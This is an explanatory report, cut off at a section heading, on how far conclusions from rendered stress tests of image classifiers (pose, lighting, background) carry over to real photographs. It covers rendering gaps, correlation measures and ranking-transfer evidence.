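# Which conclusions from rendered stress tests transfer to real images

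## What a rendered stress test is and what can be concluded from one

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of the thing in it. Most classifiers learn from labelled photographs, and their makers then score them on other photographs from the same source. The score is the share of pictures the classifier names correctly, which doesn't show where the errors lie, such as in objects seen from above or in poor light. A rendered stress test is a way to look for them. The tester builds scenes on a computer, turns them into images with the kind of software that animators use, and records the classifier's answers while changing chosen properties of the scene in a controlled way. Each of these properties (pose, lighting, background, texture) is a *factor*.

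Researchers run these tests, and so do auditors, who check a model for somebody who has to depend on it. Both want to know how the model will do on real images. A conclusion from a rendered test *transfers* if real images of the same kind of scene would lead to the same conclusion. Some kinds of conclusion depend far less on realistic rendering than others.

### A coffee mug, step by step

Most systems follow a workflow close to the one in *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), a software framework for debugging vision models. The auditor starts with a mesh, which represents the mug's surface as a net of small triangles, and image files called textures, which supply its colour and pattern. The auditor can buy a mesh online or make one by scanning a real mug.

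The mug then needs a scene with a background, a camera and at least one light. Leclerc and colleagues place objects in panoramic images of real places, which also provide the light. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used a blank background in the average colour of ImageNet because they wanted to study only recognition of the object. Many classifiers learn from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, one of which is "coffee mug".

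The next step is to choose which parameters the test will vary. Alcorn and colleagues treat the renderer as a function R(w; φ), where w is the pose, given by six numbers (three shifts and three rotations), and φ is everything else (mesh, textures, background, camera and lighting). A test of pose varies w and holds φ fixed. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test bed with nine parameters. Four set the camera's direction around the object, height, distance and roll; three set the light's direction, height and power; and two set the background's hue and saturation. The object's materials and its position at the centre of the scene stay fixed.

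Ten values for each of nine rendering parameters would make a billion images, so the auditor must choose which combinations to render. Galella and colleagues render 5,000 combinations per mesh, spread evenly over the range of every parameter. Alcorn and colleagues draw poses at random and also search for poses that push the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer. An even spread lets the auditor estimate how often the model fails within those ranges, while a targeted search proves that failures exist but gives almost no idea of how common they are.

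For each setting, the renderer computes how light travels from the lamp to the mug to the camera and writes an image file. The classifier receives that file as it would a photograph and scores each of its 1,000 categories; the highest-scoring category is its answer. The program then logs the settings, the answer, and whether it was right on one line. After thousands of lines, the auditor can sort the log by any dial. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the classifier names 90 of 100 mugs correctly with the camera near table height and 55 of 100 with the camera overhead, while nothing else in the scene differs. The *factor effect* of raising the camera is then the change in accuracy, including both its sign and its size, which here is a drop of 35 points.

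### Shortcuts, and the appeal of turning one dial

Much of the interest in these tests comes from a worry that models may get answers right for the wrong reasons. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In their plainest example, most photographs of cows contain grass, so a classifier can score well by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. A model shows *cue reliance* when it depends on a feature, such as grass, that accompanies the right answer in the training photographs but is not part of what defines the object.

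An ordinary test set will not expose the grass rule, because its photographs come from the same source as the training photographs and also show cows on grass. Exposing the rule requires pictures of cows without grass or grass without cows. Such photographs exist, but a cow on a beach usually differs from a cow in a meadow in light, distance and angle as well as background, so the auditor cannot tell which difference caused the model's error. Galella and colleagues make the same criticism of ObjectNet, a well-known set of photographs of objects in many poses and places, which offers no way to vary one factor while holding the others fixed. Photographers could in principle build a set that does, but Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, point out that building one at a useful scale would be slow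 and expensive.

In a renderer, you can change one property of a scene and keep the rest fixed by changing one number. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026), for instance, keeps every camera and object centre in place and renders the same views again with only the position of the light changed, or only the floor. Coffee mugs in photographs often have coffee in them, so a model may rely on the coffee to recognise the mug. To test for this, Leclerc and colleagues wrote a control that fills a rendered mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. Anyone could do the same with a real mug photographed from one angle, but few people would repeat it for several hundred angles.

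### Two explanations for every failure

The classifier was trained on photographs, not renders. Leclerc and colleagues mention a typical flaw in renders: ordinary scanning cannot capture how metallic or reflective a surface is, and it tends to record reflections present during the scan as part of the object's colour. So when the classifier misnames a mug in an overhead render, the cause may be the overhead view, the rendering, or the combination of the two.

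The *rendering gap* is the difference between a model's result on renders and its result on photographs of the same scenes. In the invented example, the classifier scored 90% on renders from the side and 55% on renders from above. Suppose it scored 92% and 85% on photographs of the same scenes. The gap is 2 points from the side and 30 from above, so rendering accounts for 28 of the 35 points the classifier appeared to lose when the view moved overhead. The auditor who concluded that top views hurt accuracy was right, but the one who put the loss at 35 points was badly wrong, since it was 7 points on photographs.

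Testers check the quality of their meshes. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 meshes, ran a classifier on 36 ordinary views of each, and compared renders with matching photographs. They kept the best 30. For every mesh, Galella and colleagues search for at least one setting at which a standard classifier classifies the object correctly, to avoid mistaking a bad mesh for a weakness of the model. These checks catch gross faults, but they don't establish whether the renders are equally good from every angle.

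Ruiz and colleagues point out that two classifiers trained on photographs may handle synthetic images differently, which makes their raw scores on renders hard to compare. The part of the rendering gap that differs between models is the *model-specific gap*. Their remedy is to pick an easy reference view, keep only the cases a model gets right there, and measure what share of them it still gets right after the change. This can change which model looks more robust. Suppose one model is right on 80 of 100 reference images and on 40 of those 80 once the camera moves overhead, while another is right on 50 and then on 30 of those 50. The first model gets more images right in both views, 40 against 30, but it keeps a smaller share of its correct answers, 50% against 60%. The remedy removes failures that rendering already causes in the easy view, but not a gap that appears only overhead, as it did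 with the mug.

To separate the two explanations, the auditor needs a *real reference*, meaning photographs or real trials to check the simulated result against. Leclerc and colleagues built one by hand. They made a 3D copy of a studio room, picked rendered scenes that the classifier got right and others it got wrong, and rebuilt each scene in the actual room with the actual object. A phone app overlaid a translucent copy of the render on the camera's view so they could line the two up.

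### What the auditor might write

From one log of mug images an auditor could draw at least seven kinds of conclusion, and each needs something different from the photographs.

| The auditor writes | It transfers if, on photographs, |
| --- | --- |
| "The model is 62% accurate on mugs seen from above." | accuracy on mugs from above comes out near 62%, within a margin chosen beforehand |
| "Model A beats model B on mugs." | A names more of the same pictures correctly than B does |
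| "Top views hurt." | accuracy is lower from above than from the side, with the same mugs, light and background |
| "Top views hurt more than dim light." | raising the camera costs more accuracy than dimming the lamp, each by the same amount as in the renderer |
| "These ten poses are the worst." | the model fails more often in these ten than in the other poses of the test |
| "The model will fail on this image." | the model fails on a picture of that scene, rebuilt with a real mug |
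| "The model relies on the liquid in the mug." | the model's answers change when somebody changes only the liquid in a real mug |

The 62% is an *absolute claim*, meaning a claim about a level, so the whole rendering gap affects it. Galella and colleagues make no such claims; they write that MAPS is for comparing models' sensitivity to scene factors, not for measuring absolute robustness in deployment. A *relative claim* gives an order or a difference, such as A over B, above versus side, camera versus lamp, or these poses versus the rest. It is more likely to transfer to real images, because a gap of equal size on both sides of the comparison cancels out.

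Some rows are hard to check. The comparison of top views with dim light depends on how far the camera is raised and how much the lamp is dimmed, and a phone that automatically brightens dark pictures will undo the dimming before the classifier receives the image. Photographs of the ten worst poses show little unless the photographer also shoots poses that are not on the list. If the test covered 100 poses, ten chosen at random would include, on average, one of the true worst ten.

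A forecast about a single image also needs a baseline. If the model fails on 70% of mug photographs, an auditor who always predicts failure will be right 70% of the time without learning anything from the renderer. Forecasts of success need checking as well as forecasts of failure.

The sentence about the liquid is the strongest claim because it includes a reason as well as an effect. Photographs of a real mug with and without coffee can show that the liquid affects the model's output. To call the liquid a shortcut, the auditor must also show that coffee and the label "coffee mug" occur together in the training photographs.

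A *simulation-only audit*, which uses rendered images and no real reference, yields conclusions only for the left column.

### Two measures of agreement

When several models have scores both on renders and on real images, researchers usually sum up the agreement with one of two numbers. Both run from −1 to 1. *Pearson correlation*, written r, measures how closely the pairs of scores lie along a straight line. For render scores x and photograph scores y, with means x̄ and ȳ,

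r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² ).

It reaches 1 when every extra point on renders goes with a fixed number of extra points on photographs. *Spearman rank correlation*, written ρ, throws the scores away and keeps the order. It is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, and when no two models tie it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here are five invented models.

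| Model | Renders (%) | Photographs (%) | Rank on renders | Rank on photographs | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 62 | 80 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 55 | 82 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 48 | 75 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 71 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 35 | 62 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The last column sums to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The Pearson correlation for the same scores is about 0.92. Both correlations are high even though the renders understate accuracy by 26 points on average. Both would stay the same if every model scored another 20 points lower on renders, so a high correlation does not support an absolute claim. It also does not guarantee that the comparison the auditor cared about will transfer, since "model A beats model B" is false on these photographs.

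*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes further weaknesses, found when checking robot simulators against real robots. Pearson correlation penalizes a simulator that ranks the models correctly if its scores don't rise linearly with the real ones, and small measurement errors can change it a lot when all the models score nearly alike. Spearman correlation ignores the size of the real gap between models ranked in the wrong order. If B had scored 95% on photographs, ρ would still be 0.9, but choosing A based on the renders would lose 15 points of accuracy instead of 2. Their own measure, the mean maximum rank violation, finds the largest real gap between each model and any model the simulator misorders it with, then averages these gaps across models. It is 0.8 points for the table and would be 6 with B at 95%.

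The number of models matters as well. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a study of models that turn camera images and plain-language instructions into robot movements, also compares five. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, of which 5 give a ρ of 0.9 or more and 14 give 0.7 or more. A simulator that ranked the models at random would therefore reach 0.7 about one time in nine.

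## Absolute accuracy, and when an order survives a shift in its level

The claim that a model is 62% accurate on mugs seen from above is an absolute claim, and a comparison in the 3DB paper suggests how far off such claims can be. Leclerc and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, a small, widely used classifier that correctly labels 69.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs, which are kept out of training. They collected meshes for 16 ImageNet categories, rendered each object in an easy pose on a plain white background, and compared the classifier's accuracy on those renders with its accuracy on ImageNet's photographs of the same category.

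| Category | Renders (%) | Photographs (%) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatula | 76.1 | 18 | +58.1 |
| Power drill | 87.5 | 40 | +47.5 |
| Baseball | 100 | 66 | +34.0 |
| Tennis ball | 100 | 68 | +32.0 |
| Orange | 98.5 | 72 | +26.5 |
| Lemon | 100 | 76 | +24.0 |
| Drill | 63.3 | 40 | +23.3 |
| Sandal | 88.0 | 66 | +22.0 |
| Banana | 96.8 | 82 | +14.8 |
| Golf ball | 95.0 | 82 | +13.0 |
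| Hammer | 65.6 | 54 | +11.6 |
| Shoe | 59.2 | 82 | −22.8 |
| Mug | 13.4 | 42 | −28.6 |
| Teapot | 47.8 | 80 | −32.2 |
| Pitcher | 7.9 | 52 | −44.1 |
| Bowl | 17.5 | 84 | −66.5 |

Accuracy is higher on renders than on photographs in 11 categories and lower in five. Within a category, the two accuracies differ by 31 points on average, and by almost 12 even for the hammer, where they are closest. Averaging over the categories hides most of this because errors in opposite directions cancel, leaving means of 69.8% on renders and 62.8% on photographs. ResNet-18's accuracy on the whole ImageNet validation set also happens to be 69.8%, so an auditor who compared only that figure with the render mean would think the renderer accurate to a tenth of a point.

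No single correction would make the render scores match the photograph scores. Subtracting seven points from every render score would make the averages match, but it would put the mug at 6%, further from its accuracy on photographs than before. The auditor cannot rely on the order of the categories either. The Pearson correlation between the two columns is about 0.17, and the bowl, third worst on renders, is the best of the 16 categories on photographs.

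Rendering doesn't explain all of the difference. The photographs show many different mugs, on desks and in people's hands, while the renders show one mug against white. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per category, so sampling error can move a photograph score by up to about 14 points either way, which is enough to explain the hammer and the golf ball but far too little to explain the bowl. An easy pose on a blank background should favour the renders, so the five low scores are unexpected. Four of those five objects are vessels, for which ImageNet has several similar categories. A small flaw in a mesh or an unlucky choice of pose may be enough to change the answer from one category to another, but the table doesn't show whether this happened.

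### The same renderer at 83% and at 3%

Alcorn and colleagues got two very different accuracy levels from the same renderer and meshes. They tested Inception-v3, which scores 77.45% on ImageNet, on 30 objects, all vehicles or street furniture. The classifier was right 83.23% of the time on the ordinary views used to vet the meshes, which showed each object upright and centred, at three distances and 12 angles around the vertical axis. That is within six points of its ImageNet score, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because ImageNet has 1,000 categories rather than 30, and the vetting had favoured meshes on which the classifier did well.

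Next they drew poses at random. Each of the three rotation angles could take any value, and the object could sit anywhere in the frame at any depth down to 28 units. For the median object, the classifier now classified 3.09% of the images correctly.

The ordinary views and the random poses were rendered with the same software, so unrealistic rendering is a poor explanation for the 80-point fall in accuracy between them, although the underside of a mesh may be cruder than its sides. The main difference was the mix of poses. In the random sample, a school bus lies on its roof as often as it stands on its wheels. The ordinary views kept the camera 4, 6 or 8 units from the object, whereas the ranges in the paper imply that at least 70% of the random poses put it more than 8 units away. At 28 units, an object covers about a twelfth of the image area it covers at 8. The correct answers were concentrated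 at short range.

So an accuracy level measured on rendered images can be wrong for two reasons. The images may look different from photographs, or the test may contain poses in proportions that don't match the real world. The 3.09% is a sound measure of how much of that range of poses the classifier can handle, but it is useless as a forecast of how often the classifier will misname a bus on a road. There isn't even a neutral way to give all poses equal weight, since depths spaced evenly in metres are not spaced evenly in apparent size.

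Photographs also have their own mix of views. Alcorn and colleagues remark that ImageNet reflects the taste of the people who took its pictures, and people tend to photograph a bus from the front or side, at a distance where it fills the frame. A camera on a car would capture a different mix, so neither the 77.45% nor the 3.09% is a universal level of accuracy.

The chosen range can determine a result. When Galella and colleagues searched for at least one recognisable view of each of their 2,618 meshes, three classifiers all failed on five objects, including a bullet train, a chain and a steam locomotive. These long, thin objects covered very few pixels even at the shortest distance allowed. When the camera was moved closer, one of the three classifiers recognised all five.

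Backgrounds raise the same problem. Leclerc and colleagues placed a mug in 408 panoramic environments and found the highest accuracy against skies, fields and mountains, and the lowest in indoor and city scenes. They suggest that accuracy was higher against the first group because those backgrounds are less cluttered. An average that weights mountains and kitchens equally will probably overestimate the accuracy of a model intended for kitchens.

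A little algebra separates the two errors. Suppose an audit covers several conditions s, such as camera heights. Let r(s) and p(s) be the model's accuracy on renders and on photographs under condition s, v(s) the share of s in the audit, and w(s) its share in actual use. Then

Σ v(s)·r(s) − Σ w(s)·p(s) = Σ v(s)·[r(s) − p(s)] + Σ [v(s) − w(s)]·p(s).

The left side is the error in the audit's overall figure. On the right, the sum containing r(s) − p(s) is the error from appearance, and the sum containing v(s) − w(s) is the error from sampling.

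The invented mug classifier from earlier scored 90% from the side and 55% from above on renders, against 92% and 85% on photographs. An audit that uses both views equally often would report 72.5%. If nine mugs in ten face the camera from the side in actual use, the true accuracy is 91.3%, so the audit is 18.8 points too low, with 16 points due to appearance and 2.8 to sampling. Weighting the logged results nine to one instead gives 86.5% and leaves an error of 4.8 points. This removes more than the sampling error because it also shifts weight away from the overhead view, where renders and photographs differ most. The auditor needs to know how often each view occurs in use, but someone can often find that out without testing the model on photographs. The remaining error comes from appearance, and the auditor can't correct it without some real trials.

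### Which terms cancel

To see which parts of the rendering gap cancel in a comparison, write P(m, f) for the accuracy of model m on photographs under setting f of a factor (camera at the side, camera overhead), and R(m, f) for its accuracy on renders of the same scenes. The rendering gap splits into four terms:

R(m, f) = P(m, f) − [g + a(m) + b(f) + c(m, f)].

Here g, the common gap, is the average penalty over all models and settings. The term a(m) is the extra penalty for model m, b(f) is the extra penalty for setting f, and the interaction c(m, f) is the remaining penalty specific to that model under that setting. The split is unique if a averages to zero over the models, b over the settings, and c averages to zero over the models for each setting and over the settings for each model. A positive term lowers the score on renders.

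Any two tables of scores fit the equation exactly, so it requires no assumptions about the renderer. It is useful because subtracting one render score from another cancels some of the terms.

| Kind of claim | Terms that cancel | Terms that can still spoil it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The level of one model under one setting | none | g, a, b, c |
| Which of two models is better under one setting | g, b | a, c |
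| Whether a factor hurts one model, and by how much | g, a | b, c |
| Which of two factors hurts one model more | g, a | b, c |
| Which of two models a factor hurts more, in points | g, a, b | c |

Take the choice between models A and B under a fixed setting. Let G stand for a model's whole rendering gap there, that is, all four terms together. Subtracting B's score from A's gives

R(A) − R(B) = [P(A) − P(B)] − [G(A) − G(B)].

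The first bracket is A's lead on real images, and the second is how much more accuracy A loses on renders than the other model does. If A is better on real images, it stays ahead on renders only if this extra loss is smaller than its lead. The condition doesn't limit how much accuracy either model loses. Two models could both lose 60 points and keep their order, while two others could swap places because one lost three points more than the other.

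The same subtraction works for the effect of a factor. If a model is less accurate on real top views than on real side views, it will also be less accurate on rendered top views, unless rendering lowers its side-view accuracy more than its top-view accuracy by at least the size of the real gap. When the auditor compares two factors by changing each from the same starting scene, the score on that scene cancels. The camera therefore matters more than the lamp if the model does worse on the overhead scene than on the dim one.

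When scores shift between real and synthetic images, the ranking of models can stay the same or change, and recent papers show both outcomes. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) had models that take both images and text fill in a 30-field form about each of 100 city scenes, half of them photographs and half photorealistic synthetic images. Agreement scores were lower on the synthetic half across the models, but the ranking stayed the same. The two halves showed different scenes, so rendering may not be the only cause of the drop. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026), all four object detectors scored higher on synthetic drone images than on real ones, but the detector that ranked first on real images ranked last on synthetic ones because each of the others gained more.

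### Three invented models

Here is an example with invented figures, in which every number is an accuracy in percent.

| Model | Photographs, side | Photographs, top | Renders, side | Renders, top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 70 | 70 | 48 |
| B | 84 | 66 | 50 | 34 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 60 | 28 |

Averaged over the two views, accuracy on the photographs is 80% for A, 75% for B and 65% for C. On the renders, it is 59% for A, 44% for C and 42% for B. A ranks first on both, but B and C swap places.

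The order changes because the gaps differ. A and C each lose 21 points on average and B loses 33, so the common gap g is 25, with a(B) = +8 and a(A) = a(C) = −4. The factor terms and interactions are small, none larger than 1.4 points. B's real lead over C is 10 points, but B loses 12 more points than C, so C appears to lead by 2. A still leads both models. It loses the same amount as C, so its 15-point lead over C is unchanged, and it loses 12 points less than B, so its real lead of 5 points over B appears to be 17.

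An average over views can hide which views reverse the order of two models. From the side, B's real lead over C is 4 points and its extra penalty is 14, so C leads by 10 in the renders. From above, B's real lead is 16 and its extra penalty is 10, so B still leads in the renders. An auditor who cared only about overhead cameras would have chosen correctly between B and C.

Top views lower every model's accuracy on both photographs and renders. Accuracy falls by 20 points for A, 18 for B and 30 for C on photographs, and by 22, 16 and 32 on renders. Each model's drop differs by 2 points between the two media, and C loses the most and B the least in both. The renderer therefore estimates the effect of top views almost exactly, even though it misstates average accuracy by 25 points and ranks one of the three pairs of models in the wrong order.

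With only the last two columns, the auditor couldn't tell which of these conclusions to trust, because the real lead equals the lead on renders plus the leading model's extra penalty, which is unknown. But the auditor may be able to bound that penalty. If earlier checks against photographs had found that models' rendering gaps never differed by more than 12 points, any lead of more than 12 points on renders would be safe. A's leads of 17 and 15 would pass, but C's lead of 2 would not. This limit comes from other models, though, so a new design might exceed it.

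### Points, shares, floors and ceilings

So far, this report has measured a factor's effect in percentage points. This choice matters most when a model's accuracy on renders is far from its accuracy on photographs. Suppose that raising the camera lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% on photographs and from 20% to 12% on renders (these numbers are also invented).

| How to measure the loss | Photographs, 90% to 70% | Renders, 20% to 12% |
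| --- | --- | --- |
| Points lost | 20 | 8 |
| Share of accuracy kept | 78% | 60% |
| Growth in errors | from 10% to 30%, three times as many | from 80% to 88%, a tenth more |

The renders understate the camera's effect when it is measured in points of accuracy, barely show it when it is measured by growth in errors, and overstate it when it is measured by the share of accuracy kept. All three descriptions are correct. Top views hurt accuracy on every row, so the sign of an effect doesn't depend on the measure, but a claim about its size means little until the auditor names the measure used.

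Even the order of effects can change with the measure. In the example of the three models, B loses fewer points than A from the top view on both photographs and renders, so the claim that A is more sensitive than B transfers when the loss is measured in points. It doesn't transfer when the measure is the share of side-view accuracy each model keeps. B keeps more than A on photographs (78.6% against 77.8%) but less on renders (68.0% against 68.6%), though both differences are tiny. The measure that Ruiz and colleagues use, which follows the cases a model gets right in the easy view, is also a kind of share, so the same reversal can occur with it.

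Accuracy is also bounded at 0% and 100%, and effects on it shrink near both limits. A classifier's margin on an image is the correct category's score minus the highest score among the other categories, and its answer is right when the margin is positive. Suppose that margins follow a bell curve across images and that raising the camera lowers every margin by the same amount, enough to take a model from 90% accuracy to 70%. The number of percentage points a model loses from this shift then depends on its starting accuracy.

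| Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 94.2 | 4.8 |
| 90 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

A strong factor looks weak when accuracy starts at 99%, because most images have margin to spare, or at 5%, because most are already misclassified. ResNet-18 scored 7.9% on the rendered pitcher, so in a test that starts from those renders, no factor could lower its accuracy by more than 7.9 points. It scored 100% on the lemon, the baseball and the tennis ball, so a better model could not outscore it on those objects.

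Alcorn and colleagues' lighting check is a real example of the floor effect. They repeated the random poses under bright, medium and dark light and took, for each object, the largest difference in accuracy between any two lights. The median difference was 2.29 points. They correctly infer that accuracy is low under all three lights. But the small difference does not show that lighting hardly matters, because 2.29 points is about three quarters of the median accuracy, 3.09%.

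A floor makes a ranking harder for an auditor to detect, but doesn't reverse it by itself. Suppose two models score 90% and 80% on photographs and both drop to about 5% on renders. The better model loses about 85 points and the other about 75, so the extra loss cancels its 10-point lead. The order still survives, however large the drops, if the renderer lowers every model's accuracy by the same rule and that rule always gives a higher score to the model with higher real accuracy. But on 1,000 renders, a score near 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a lead that has shrunk from 10 points to half a point can't be distinguished from noise.

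Galella and colleagues avoid the limits of accuracy by analysing the margin directly. For each pairing of a model with a mesh, they fit an equation that predicts the margins on 5,000 renders from the camera, light and background settings. Unlike accuracy, which cannot fall below zero, a margin can keep falling after the answer becomes wrong. Before fitting, they rescale the margins of each pairing to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This removes any penalty that lowers all of a model's margins equally or shrinks them all in proportion. In the terms used above, g and a(m) drop out, while b(f) and c(m, f) remain.

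Standardized coefficients cannot be converted into accuracy. A coefficient of −0.4 for camera distance would mean that a one-standard-deviation increase in distance lowers the margin by 0.4 standard deviations. Since the standard deviation of distance depends on the range the tester chose, a wider range can move distance up the ranking of factors without any change in the model.

### A theorem about consistent comparison

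Statisticians have asked a related question about synthetic data in general. In *Synthetic Data*, a report for the Royal Society, Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022) consider an organisation that holds private records and releases synthetic ones resembling them so that outsiders can develop models for it. They write that, for this to work, a researcher who finds that model A outperforms model B on the synthetic data should reach the same conclusion on the real data. They also suspect that the synthetic data could differ from the real data in some respects without changing the results of such comparisons.

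Xu, Sun and Cheng (2023), in *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation*, proved a version of this for tasks with two possible labels. They compare two families of classifiers. They take two members of each family, the one that does best on real data and the one that does best on synthetic data, and measure the errors of all four on real data. The comparison is *consistent* if the same family wins whether the members are chosen using real or synthetic data. The result is therefore about training on synthetic data and testing on real data, the reverse of a rendered stress test, in which models trained on photographs are tested on renders.

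The theorem gives a sufficient condition built from three ingredients.

- The similarity of the inputs. Let r(x) be the probability density of input x in the real data divided by its density in the synthetic data. The two distributions have *(V, d)-fidelity* if, for every number C of 1 or more, inputs at least C times as common in the real data make up at most V·C^(−d) of the real data, and inputs at least C times as common in the synthetic data make up at most V·C^(−d) of the synthetic data. A small V and a large d mean close resemblance.
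- The error in the labels. Let η(x) be the chance that input x has the positive label in the real data and η̃(x) the same chance in the synthetic data. The label error δ is the root-mean-square difference between them over the real inputs.
- The excess errors. Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the amounts by which the best member of each family exceeds the lowest error that any classifier could reach on the real data. Family F₂ is the better one, so Φ₂ < Φ₁.

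With q = d²/(d + 1)² and a constant K that depends only on V and d and approaches 1 as d grows, the comparison is consistent if

4K·δ^q + 4δ ≤ Φ₁ − K·Φ₂^q.

The left side grows with the label error, and the right side is a discounted version of the better family's lead. As in the ranking condition, an order survives if the lead is large enough to outweigh the distortion, even if the distributions don't match. If the better family contains a perfect classifier for the task (Φ₂ = 0) and the synthetic labels are correct (δ = 0), any real lead is enough at any level of fidelity that the definition covers.

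Outside that special case, the condition is hard to meet. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the real density is 2x and the synthetic density is 2 − 2x, for x between 0 and 1. This pair satisfies (2, 1)-fidelity, and the formula gives K ≈ 4.76 and q = 1/4. If the labels are perfect and the better family's error is 0.01 percentage points above the best possible, the theorem guarantees the order only if the worse family's error is at least 48 points above it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the order survives in many cases where the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

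Their simulations are more informative about ordinary cases. They trained simple classifiers with four different sets of input variables on data where only a fraction of the inputs followed the real distribution, then counted how often each pair was ranked correctly over 100 runs. With 20% realistic inputs, a pair with a narrow real gap was ranked correctly in 32% of runs under one method of generating the labels and 26% under another. For a pair with a wider gap, the rates were 60% and 53%. Every comparison that involved the correctly specified classifier was right in all 100 runs. With 80% realistic inputs, the narrow pair was ranked correctly in 96% and 97% of runs. The 26% rate is below the 50% expected from chance, so the unrealistic inputs were biasing the narrow comparison towards the wrong order, and more runs of the same kind would only have made that order look more certain.

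They also construct a case in which every synthetic label is correct, but the order reverses because the synthetic data has the wrong proportions of inputs. In a numerical example, inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the true label is positive for inputs above zero. In the real data 80% of inputs are above zero, and in the synthetic data 20% are. Each classifier answers "positive" when an input is farther from zero than some threshold. A flexible family of classifiers may use any threshold from 0 to 1/2, and a restricted family any from 1/4 to 1/3. With thresholds chosen on real data, the flexible family makes 20% errors on real data and the restricted family 35%. With thresholds chosen on synthetic data, the flexible family uses 1/2 and makes 50% errors on real data, while the restricted family uses 1/3 and makes 40%.

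An auditor with a renderer could check little of the theorem's condition. Labels are easy to check, except in views where nobody could identify the object, because whoever places a mug in a scene knows that it is a mug. Fidelity can't be checked because it concerns the density of every possible image. It fails if even 1% of real photographs contain something the renderer can never produce, because the permitted share V·C^(−d) shrinks to zero as C grows. The excess errors depend on the models' accuracy on real images, which a simulation-only audit doesn't have.

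The order of two finished models can survive very unrealistic images because it depends only on the images that exactly one model gets right. A's lead over B equals the share of images that only A gets right minus the share that only B gets right. If A alone is right on 12% of photographs and B alone on 7%, A leads by 5 points, however many of the other 81% both models get right. Even if rendering severely distorts that 81%, the ranking transfers as long as the models still succeed or fail together there and A's solo successes still outnumber B's.

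## Whether the ranking of models carries over

A model that is more accurate than its rival on photographs is also more accurate on renders, unless its accuracy drops so much more than its rival's that it loses its lead. Only testing can show how often this happens. Several groups have scored the same models on artificial and real images, and their results range from perfect agreement to reversed rankings. Most of them used images from generative models or robot simulators, so there is less evidence on rendered images than the number of studies suggests.

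### How well rankings hold between two sets of photographs

Rankings can also change when a tester swaps one set of photographs for another, so it would be unfair to hold a renderer to a stricter standard than a second set of photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compares classifiers, which newer models have long since replaced, on ImageNet's own test photographs and on new photographs collected in much the same way. In one comparison, which counted an answer as right if the correct category was among the model's five best guesses, the 12 best models kept their order except for four swaps between neighbours. The two models in each swap were within 0.2 points of each other on both tests.

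In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on images like those it had learned from against its accuracy on a different kind. They first rescaled both axes with the probit transform, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. A straight line then explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet classifiers tested on the newly collected photographs, and 98.4% among 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. In one experiment, which used renders, a line explained 97.5% of the variation among 39 models that estimate an object's pose when the lighting and textures changed. Those models were both trained and tested on renders, so the result is not evidence about photographs.

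Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Models that recognised tumour tissue with about 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. On wildlife photographs, the relationship between accuracy at familiar and new camera locations was different for models first trained on ImageNet than for models trained only on wildlife photographs, so two models with equal scores at familiar locations could score differently at new ones.

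In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) compared network designs (architectures) rather than finished models. Their dataset matches ImageNet in size but shares none of its categories, and no human checked its labels. They retrained nine architectures on it from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. The study's conditions made the order easier to preserve, which limits what the result shows about stress tests. The nine designs span about a decade of rapid progress, so many of the gaps between them are wide, and retraining let every network adapt to the new images, which a stress test does not allow.

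Two papers from 2025 argue that the straight lines depend a lot on the choice of test images. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) point out that a model that relies on shortcuts should do badly on unfamiliar images, yet often does well on popular benchmarks. They attribute this to the benchmarks, which leave out the changes that would make the shortcuts fail. In the earlier example, this would mean that the new photographs still show cows on grass.

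Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the standard test sets for groups of images on which the usual pattern breaks. They found coherent groups, sometimes more than half of a test set, on which the models that did better on familiar images did worse. Because they searched for such groups, their results don't show how often a group chosen for some other reason would reverse a ranking. But an auditor who renders cows on beaches is also choosing images on which a shortcut fails. The near-perfect lines are therefore a fair guide for a broad mixture of images, but probably too optimistic for a narrow test of one weakness.

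### Ten algorithms and a crowd of rendered people

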